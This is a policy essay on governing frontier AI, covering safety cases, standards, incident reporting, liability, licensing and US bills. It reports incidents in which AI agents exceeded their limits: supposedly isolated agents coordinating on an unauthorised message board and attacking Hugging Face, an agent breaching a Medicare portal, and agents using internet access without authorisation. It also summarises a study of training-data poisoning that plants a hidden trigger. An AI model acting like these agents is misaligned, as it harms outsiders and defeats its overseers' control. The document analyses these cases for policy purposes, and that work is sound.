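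The total is encouraging, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws were. An unprotected administrator account could matter more than hundreds of outdated settings. Repairs may also fall behind discovery. If AI finds 100 flaws a week and staff can fix 60, the list of unfixed flaws will reach 2,080 after a year, and it would be very useful to anyone who stole it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that discovering a vulnerability protects a service only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the fix. A government should therefore report the median time to repair a serious flaw alongside the number found.

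OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage while access to the strongest models is limited, and that they should use it to fix old problems such as weak access controls and neglected maintenance. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells the models that defenders would use. However, open-weight models lag only a short time behind the strongest models, which is an independent reason to act quickly.

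In early July 2026, AISI described using the same approach on itself, with frontier models looking for errors in the set-up of its research platform. The incident later that month involved internet access that AISI had deliberately given its agents, which a search for errors would not necessarily flag.

### Safe by design

A system is safe by design if its makers treat safety as a requirement from the start of development rather than adding it just before release. The idea comes from computer security, where it is usually called "secure by design".

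In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computers. One was least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. Commercial software companies often ignored this advice, sold products quickly and fixed them later. In January 2002, after a series of damaging attacks on Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft stopped work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers looked for flaws, and in 2004 it made a security process compulsory for its main products. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from several other countries, including Britain, asked all software makers to take similar responsibility for their customers' security.

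The idea applies only partly to AI. A software company can rule out a whole class of flaws, for example by using a programming language that prevents certain memory errors. No known training method rules out deception, and engineers can't predict a model's behaviour by reading its code. For now, a safe design mostly limits what a model learns, what it can access and how long it could run unnoticed.

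When preparing training data, a developer decides what to leave out and checks where the rest came from. In 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting 250 documents in a language model's training data could give it a hidden trigger that made it produce gibberish. About the same number worked on models of very different sizes, so a larger training set did not dilute the effect.

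AISI has also studied leaving dangerous biology out of training data. In October 2026 it reported that this filtering worked well on open-weight protein models and was selective in what it removed, but that further training might undo it. An earlier experiment on language models, by AISI and the research group EleutherAI, had more promising results. Those models resisted further training on 300 million tokens of the excluded material. Developers therefore have to test how well filtering lasts on their own type of model.

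During training, agents practise on simulated computers, and the developer has to keep them contained there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes training its frontier models without live internet access and continually testing the containment with its strongest models. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone or something must first notice the problem and give the order, which may take much longer.

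Internal use of a model needs its own approval. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. It notes that laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, now require plans for managing the risks of internal use. A developer that designs for safety would decide in advance which company systems the model may access and who reads the monitoring alerts.

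The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A company may interpret "adequately" more loosely after a competitor's launch. Before it runs the tests, it should therefore write down which results would stop a release. For an open-weight model, the company should also test versions that others could make through further training.

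Developers designing a model can easily forget to plan for its withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it began to restore the previous version within days. It could do this because it still had a working older model and its customers could switch without rebuilding anything. In August, OpenAI replaced an older model with GPT-5, but soon brought the old one back after many users complained. A hospital or power company that has built its procedures around a model would find it harder to switch. Developers should tell such customers how little notice they might get, and rehearse the switch with them.

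### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks that main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that the argument must be defensible, so its writer has to expect it to be challenged.

British offshore oil companies have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case because it knows the platform best, and can't operate until the regulator accepts it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments fund research on safety cases, encourage AI companies to produce and share them, and consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. AISI researchers Hilton, Buhl and colleagues made a similar argument in *Safety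 Cases*, writing that the method could help companies keep the safety promises they had made at the Seoul summit, though they listed unsolved questions about how to apply it.

AISI published a template in 2024 for the simplest kind of safety case, an "inability" argument. A developer claiming that its model can't break into a well-defended company network has to show what skills an intruder would need, that its tests cover those skills, and that the model failed the tests despite serious efforts to make it succeed. OpenAI can't make that argument for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded 12 times out of 12 on AISI's hardest range. It has to argue instead that its safeguards stop attackers from using the model's ability.

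That argument is more fragile. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people a year try to misuse a model, and bypassing its safeguards takes seven hours. If 10% of them persist and the company stops half of those in time, ten succeed. Someone then posts a working method online, which cuts the time needed to ten minutes. If 90% now persist and the company still stops half, 90 succeed. The safety case no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed. A good case therefore lists the events that would invalidate it and the company's planned response to each. In May 2025 AISI published an example safety case for safeguards that links the effort needed to bypass them to the risk in roughly this way.

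Most safety cases concern a finished product. AISI's first plans, in August 2024, also covered training, and OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. At the time, the company had paused training of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave.

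OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. This is fair, since a reactor's designers can usually say what each valve does, whereas training is meant to give a model abilities it didn't have before. A safety case for training therefore has to rest mainly on containment and a promise to stop and reassess at agreed points. OpenAI has since introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Outsiders can't judge how demanding those reviews are unless someone independent reads the cases.

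### How a practice becomes a standard

A technical standard states a requirement precisely enough that different people can check whether a product meets it. Many standards begin as research results or lessons from accidents. A public body then publishes guidance, some companies adopt it, a standards organisation writes a formal version, and a legislature may refer to it in law.

British rules for internet-connected devices went through every stage of this process, while rules for frontier AI developers have gone through fewer. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) accompanied a request that companies publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 16 companies promised such policies at the Seoul summit and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025.

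| Step | Passwords on smart devices | Developers' safety policies |
|---|---|---|
| Research or experience | 2016: malware called Mirai takes over huge numbers of devices, using factory-set passwords | 2023: a few developers and researchers propose tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities |
| Guidance | October 2018: British code of practice | October 2023: British guidance before the Bletchley summit |
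| Adoption | A few manufacturers sign up | 2024–2025: 20 companies promise policies and 12 publish them |
| Formal standard | 2020: European standard EN 303 645 | Companies cite general standards, such as ISO 42001 on managing AI |
| Law | April 2024: British law bans universal default passwords | 2025: EU code of practice, and California's law on frontier AI |

The device rules took five and a half years to get from guidance to law. If the doubling time in AISI's February estimate held for that long, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow more than 16,000-fold. The trend is unlikely to hold exactly, but a standard that listed today's dangerous abilities would be obsolete by then. A standard for frontier AI should specify what a developer has to demonstrate and leave the test tasks and limits to a separate document that experts can update every few months.

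Developers' safety policies became a legal requirement in about two years, largely because they did not first become formal standards. As a result, lawmakers require companies to have policies before anyone has agreed how to measure whether a policy is good enough.

A formal standard can have legal force without being compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies with a duty if it follows a European standard that the Commission has approved for that duty. Until such a standard exists for the most capable models, companies can rely on the code of practice. California requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. British guidance could therefore become relevant under Californian law if enough of the industry accepted it, although no British law requires anyone to follow it. OpenAI's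 *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, cites ISO 42001 among its influences.

### AISI's paper and its American counterpart

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is still at the guidance stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it says that AI progress has overtaken several existing ways of managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. The paper follows Burnham's commitment at the United Nations in September to work towards standards for secure and transparent development.

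AISI writes that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes that best practice could later inform formal standards. Because the paper is voluntary, however, a company can welcome it and change nothing. AISI could ask each developer to state publicly which practices it follows, which it will adopt and by when, and why it rejects the others. British listed companies have reported on their governance in a similar way, called "comply or explain", since the 1990s.

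Four days later, the American government published a more specific document, with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. CAISI wrote the practices with CISA and the NSA, and tied many of them to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework, which companies' security teams already know.

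The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. Actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking don't count. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. These definitions help people compare developers' incident counts, which they couldn't do if one developer included near misses and another didn't.

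AISI's accident in July offers a rough check on whether the practices have any substance.

| What went wrong in AISI's tests | Corresponding American practice |
|---|---|
| Agents had open access to the internet | Limit network access, to an approved list where possible, and send the rest through a monitored gateway |
| Instructions didn't explain what agents could do online | State the task's scope, its limits and the rules of engagement |
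| Later agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left | Use infrastructure only once where possible, and restrict communication between agents |
| The general alarm caught the activity only afterwards | Build ways to block or stop an agent quickly |

An organisation that had followed these practices would probably have avoided much of the harm. But the agencies wrote them after a summer of such incidents, so it is unsurprising that they fit past incidents well. It is harder to say whether they would prevent a new kind of incident. AISI has made similar changes to its own tests.

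Some of the practices are also much easier to check than others. An auditor can look at a list of approved websites, but it is less clear what would count as failing to "abide by good engineering practices". The phrase "where possible" gives a company room to decide that a measure was not possible.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST intends to use the findings to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Companies that have never heard of CAISI use those guidelines, so a practice included in them will reach far more people than one published in a separate document about AI.

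### Proposed international standards

Britain is seeking international agreement before it passes its own law on frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office has published the four principles behind Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact and promised details of international standards. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) notes that many of the principles had appeared two weeks earlier in a report by the parliamentary committee he chairs.

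The principles are not yet specific enough to serve as standards. One is that developers should report incidents quickly. To make this a standard, the drafters would have to define an incident, name who receives the report and set a deadline. They might require a developer to notify its national institute within 72 hours whenever an agent gains access to a computer outside its task. It would then be clear whether a company had complied. The American definitions would be a good starting point, since most leading developers are American and their government has already approved the wording.

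Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. President Trump has dismissed international rules for AI, and China isn't a member of the institutes' network. A modest technical standard is more likely to succeed than a treaty, because companies can adopt it without their governments signing anything. The network's members have already agreed on a first guide to evaluation, and definitions of incidents would be a natural next subject.

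Buyers and governments would also need a way to check a company's claims. The Cabinet Office has promised support for AI verification, the developing field of checking how a company built and tested a system, but hasn't yet given details.

### Whether developers will write standards to suit themselves

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal for federal rules, objects that a few powerful developers write their own safeguards with almost no oversight. It proposes that government agencies publish within six months a hazard scale modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and that independent examiners work inside the companies.

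Some evidence supports the complaint. Eight of the 20 companies that promised a safety policy hadn't published one by the end of 2025, and the policies that exist rarely include a numerical limit on risk. But developers don't always ask for weak rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It recommends that governments build on emerging industry standards but keep authority over the requirements. OpenAI's call for documents before training would go further than anything AISI has requested if governments made it binding.

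Strict standards can serve a company's interests too. A large developer can afford to produce hundreds of pages of documentation and keep a permanent team of auditors, but a university or a small competitor may not. Anyone judging a draft standard should therefore consider both how demanding it is and who would struggle to comply.

An aviation accident shows the risk of relying on safety documents that companies write themselves. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had prepared much of its safety case beforehand. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence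 and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, had failed to notice or object.

The company's interest explains only part of that failure, because the customer had good reason to want a safe aircraft and accepted the document anyway. An institute that reviews developers' safety cases needs staff with the time and knowledge to reject one, and if it has never sent one back, it is probably not reading them closely enough.

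Developers have to take part in writing standards, since they know which controls work on a real training run. The institute can let them propose text while keeping control of the final draft. It should publish each company's comments alongside the institute's replies, so that readers can see which companies asked for weaker requirements. Before adopting the draft, it should compare the requirements with what the leading developers do now. If all of them already comply, the standard may still bring slower companies up to their level, but it won't make the most capable models safer.

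## Policies that reward safe design

A developer that delays a release to fix a safeguard bears the cost of the delay, but most of the people the safeguard protects have no connection to the developer. The developer may also lose customers to a competitor that skips the work. Governments can strengthen the incentive for safe design in many ways, from asking developers for promises to banning a kind of AI. Stricter measures change behaviour more reliably but need better evidence, and an institute is often the public body best placed to supply it.

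### Voluntary pledges

A pledge works mainly through reputation. A company that has publicly promised to test its models for dangerous biological skills can expect to be asked why if it stops, and it can pay for the tests with less worry if its competitors have made the same promise. Governments can arrange pledges in weeks, on subjects that no statute yet defines.

The American government relied heavily on voluntary commitments in 2026. *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a June executive order set up voluntary cyber reviews of advanced models. The White House accord of September also rests on companies' promises. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anyone can ask on 1 January which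 companies have done so, a check that a promise to "prioritise safety" doesn't allow.

Companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. Researchers scored 16 of them on a 2023 set of commitments to the White House. The average score was 53% overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to copy it. The researchers relied on public evidence, so some companies may have done more than their scores reflect.

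An institute can help by drafting promises that someone can check, such as four weeks of access to every major model before release, and by publishing a yearly list of who kept them. But nobody can enforce these promises when a competitor has just launched a better model and keeping them has become expensive.

### Public procurement

A government can also refuse to buy products that do not meet safety standards. In 1964 Congress told the agency that buys cars for the American government to set safety standards for those cars. Many of these requirements soon became part of the first compulsory standards for all new cars. In the mid-1980s the same agency ordered about 5,000 Fords with airbags, when carmakers doubted that anyone would pay for airbags.

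A health service could require an AI supplier to show independent tests of its safeguards, give notice before changing the model and keep an older version ready. The effect depends on the size of the contract. If a safeguard costs £20 million and the supplier keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, a £200 million contract would earn it £40 million in profit and justify the expense, but a £50 million contract would earn it only £10 million.

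The institute's role is to write the tests and check the results, which most purchasing officials could not do. American federal buyers already require a security authorisation for cloud services, but it mainly covers whether the service protects the government's data and doesn't establish whether an AI model would help a hacker.

Procurement has little influence over a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere, and none over models that the developer never sells. Its influence also weakens once a department depends on one supplier. A growing number of waivers is good evidence that officials have stopped insisting on the safety requirements.

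### Transparency duties

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed at frontier developers. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must include independent assessments, security for unreleased model weights and a system for responding to incidents. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

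The law lets each company write its own rules and then makes them binding. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise little. If a company writes that it will not release a model that passes a particular hacking test, the attorney general can enforce that commitment. If it writes only that it will "consider appropriate mitigations", there is hardly anything to enforce. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

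*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after the law passed, defends the law as a way to gather evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so California lets companies choose their methods but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check. The report says several practical decisions remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also concludes that California needs more capacity for evaluation and must respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

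New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. An institute can make all of these laws more useful by comparing companies' frameworks and testing whether the claims in their release reports are true. A law is failing if the frameworks get longer each year but contain fewer commitments that a company could break.

The European Union asks developers for more but publishes less. Its July 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then sends the EU AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. It must normally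 also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find suitable ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Office sees far more than the public does, so outsiders have to trust its staff to read the reports critically. Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so there has been little time to find out whether the staff do read them critically.

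### Reporting incidents and near misses

When companies have to report incidents, other developers and governments can learn what went wrong before the same thing happens to them. Companies also have a reason to prevent incidents that they would have to explain. The main rules differ in who has to report and how fast.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger |
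| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to the EU AI Office | From 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Essential services and some of their suppliers, to regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 |

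Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents are a good test of these rules. One was the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly enough for two members of Congress to introduce a bill in response on 23 July.

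In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, at least nine weeks later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

SB 53 might not have required a report of either incident. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether a secret message board qualifies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would cover such cases more clearly. Its reportable incidents include loss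 of control without requiring an injury, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version.

SB 53's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach by the end of June, a 15-day limit would have required a report by mid-July, ten days before AISI's own agents began taking unauthorised actions on the open internet. The report might have led AISI to restrict its agents' access if the authority that received it had passed it on.

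The Medicare breach exposes another gap, since a report to California or the EU would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. Australian law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal data they hold, but Medicare's operators could not report an intrusion they didn't know about. A good rule would therefore require the developer to notify its own regulator, the victim and the victim's government.

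Britain's bill has the same weakness. It puts the main reporting duty on organisations such as hospitals and energy companies, although the developer has the logs of what an agent did. The Cabinet Office said in October that the government would explore changes to the bill and the wider rules to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. It also said the government would look at how to identify and report near misses. It promised to work out the details with MPs, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry out the changes. Officials expect that a major incident involving agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

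These plans will help most if they cover developers' tests. The attack on Hugging Face and AISI's accident both began in a test and harmed or threatened outsiders who ran no essential service. Ministers have already proposed powers to inspect AI companies, so requiring those companies to report near misses would be a modest addition.

Near-miss reports can easily overwhelm whoever receives them. Ten analysts who each read 20 logs a day would need 500 working days to get through 100,000 flagged logs, the number in AISI's November account of monitoring at Anthropic. An institute should therefore define which events count, ask for summaries of the rest and publish the lessons without naming companies. It should be suspicious of a large developer that reports nothing. Employees can reveal what a company leaves out, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most of the frameworks it compared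 protect whistleblowers, though New York's law doesn't.

### Independent verification

A developer that expects an outsider to check its work has less to gain from a safety policy it doesn't follow. The value of the check depends on what the outsider judges. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* points out that the July bill set two tests. An auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, and the very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. A company with a weak framework could easily pass the audit but might fail the verifier's review.

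Americans disagree about who should do this verification. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to supply it at first, because a private market does not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that licensing private verifiers would be better than giving CAISI a larger budget, because the necessary tests have not yet been invented. This is too pessimistic about individual models, which CAISI already evaluates, but fairer about whole companies, which nobody has an agreed method for judging.

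Verifiers who depend on the developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tried a different system at a randomly selected group of plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

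An institute could run a similar system for AI by assigning the verifiers, paying them from a levy on developers and repeating a sample of their tests. The July bill would have let developers hire their own verifiers, subject to licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on verifiers' independence.

Licensing also needs a capable regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for establishing the official responsible for this in a single line of its definitions. An earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, an American legal research group.

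### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, which ought to give it a reason to prevent that harm. The main difficulty is that a very large accident can cost more than the developer owns. Suppose a £20 million safeguard cuts the probability of a £10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. It reduces the expected damage by 0.8% of £10 billion, or £80 million, so it is worth buying from society's point of view.

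But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying £1 billion, the safeguard saves it only 0.8% of that sum, or £8 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. If the law instead requires £5 billion of insurance, and the premium equals the expected payout, the safeguard cuts the premium from £50 million to £10 million. The developer then saves £40 million, so it buys the safeguard.

| Amount at stake | Expected cost without safeguard | Expected cost with safeguard | Saving | Does it buy the £20 million safeguard? |
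|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | £10 million | £2 million | £8 million | No |
| £2.5 billion | £25 million | £5 million | £20 million | It breaks even |
| £5 billion | £50 million | £10 million | £40 million | Yes |
| £10 billion | £100 million | £20 million | £80 million | Yes |

Insurance rewards safe design only if the insurer can tell a good safeguard from a bad one. If it charges every developer the same premium, developers save nothing by being careful. An institute can help by testing how hard a safeguard is to get around and publishing the result in a form that insurers can use.

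Victims' ability to prove their case in court matters just as much. If they could do so only 40% of the time, the £5 billion policy would make the safeguard worth £16 million to the developer, who would again decline to install it. Victims need the agent's logs to prove what happened, so a duty to keep logs makes liability more effective. The developer would also decline if installing the safeguard delayed a launch and cost another £30 million in sales, because the total cost of £50 million would exceed the £40 million saving, although society would still gain from the safeguard.

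Insurers have no long record of AI accidents to base prices on, and in late 2025 several in America sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The nuclear industry solved a similar problem by sharing the risk. The owner of each American reactor site buys a limited policy, and after a serious accident every reactor's owner has to contribute, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. This also gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others operate.

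California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which it calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised product liability law that treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims of a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless, though the law mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data.

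Liability is least useful against the worst outcomes. A company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that destroys the courts or the company, and its managers may not expect to be around to pay damages. A government has to act on risks of that size before the harm occurs.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer can't sell a model until a regulator approves it. Developers must then do safety work to reach the market, and a competitor can't get there first by neglecting it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) made a related argument for independent monitors inside AI companies, writing that legislation was necessary to bind every company. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already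 does.

A formal system has advantages over an informal one. A company would know which tests it had to pass and could appeal against a refusal, whereas a private request from the White House leaves no decision for a court to review. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law nevertheless proposed a weaker arrangement, with evaluation before release, no power to block and liability as a backstop (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By September, Senate negotiators were considering both a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

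An institute would normally run or check the tests, but a licence based on them can give false reassurance. American regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A licensing body that approves every application on time and rarely asks for changes may be relying too much on the applicant.

A licensing law also needs a separate trigger for models in internal use, such as the first time one runs with internet access.

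### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress or in draft. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in who checks the models and how much a developer has to prove.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
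|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Introduced in July, later revised | Introduced | Discussion draft, released 2 December |
| Who checks | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Route to release | No binding federal safety standards | Regulator's approval | Tests against government standards, before internal use as well as release |
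| Power to stop a model | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by blocking release or ordering an emergency halt |
| Limits on pace | No direct provision | No direct provision | CAISI may require them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The last row reflects a quick change in American politics. The July version of FRONTIER, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have stopped states from adding new rules on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

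Under FRONTIER's July text, a developer in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, could have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. If the $5 billion were a year's revenue, that fine would be about 7% of daily revenue for a company at the threshold. Defying an emergency order could have cost $10 million a day, or about 73% of daily revenue.

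The emergency power would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, and the government would have borne the burden of proof. These limits would have protected companies from arbitrary orders, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have fallen below the harm threshold.

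Verifiers would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This benchmark was weak because a model could pass without a safeguard that was worth its cost. Suppose the model in the liability example brings £1 billion of benefits. Without the safeguard, its expected accident cost is £100 million, so it passes, even though spending £20 million on the safeguard would prevent £80 million of expected damage. A better benchmark would also require the developer to have adopted every safeguard worth more than it cost.

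The SAFE AI Act would change a developer's choices most, because it covers internal models and puts government testers where they can see how the company works. Its weakness is that most measures other than the emergency power, which would start almost immediately, would take 18 months to start. If AISI's February trend continued, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. Congress could bring forward the duties that need little preparation, such as reporting incidents and keeping logs.

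None of the three bills is likely to become law quickly. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Members have also proposed a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

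### Limits on the pace of capability growth

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit reduces the reward for rushing. If a developer can exceed the limit only by showing its safeguards are adequate, safety research becomes the quickest way to a better model.

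Some developers also want limits. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit in stages as safeguards improve. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, went further, writing that governments would need to define a safe frontier in law in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

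There is no agreed way to measure the model capabilities that a policy would limit. In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offers to collaborate but argues that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's skills without making it better at predicting text. Capabilities could also grow under a limit on computing power. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given result every year, a company with a fixed supply can do twice as much each year as it did the year before.

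The form of the limit also affects competition. Suppose one developer scores 100 on some measure and another scores 80, and the law lets both improve by 10% a year. After five years they reach 161 and 129, so the leader's advantage has grown from 20 points to 32. A common ceiling of 120 would let the second company catch up. A leading developer might reasonably prefer the first rule, so legislators should notice which companies are asking for each rule.

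An institute would contribute most by keeping several measures, some of them secret, and applying them to internal models as well as released ones. If a developer's official score stays flat while its agents complete much longer tasks, the limit probably doesn't cover the growth that matters.

### Prohibition

A ban removes any reward for being first, so no developer has to worry about a competitor getting ahead. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, but banning a way of developing AI is much harder.

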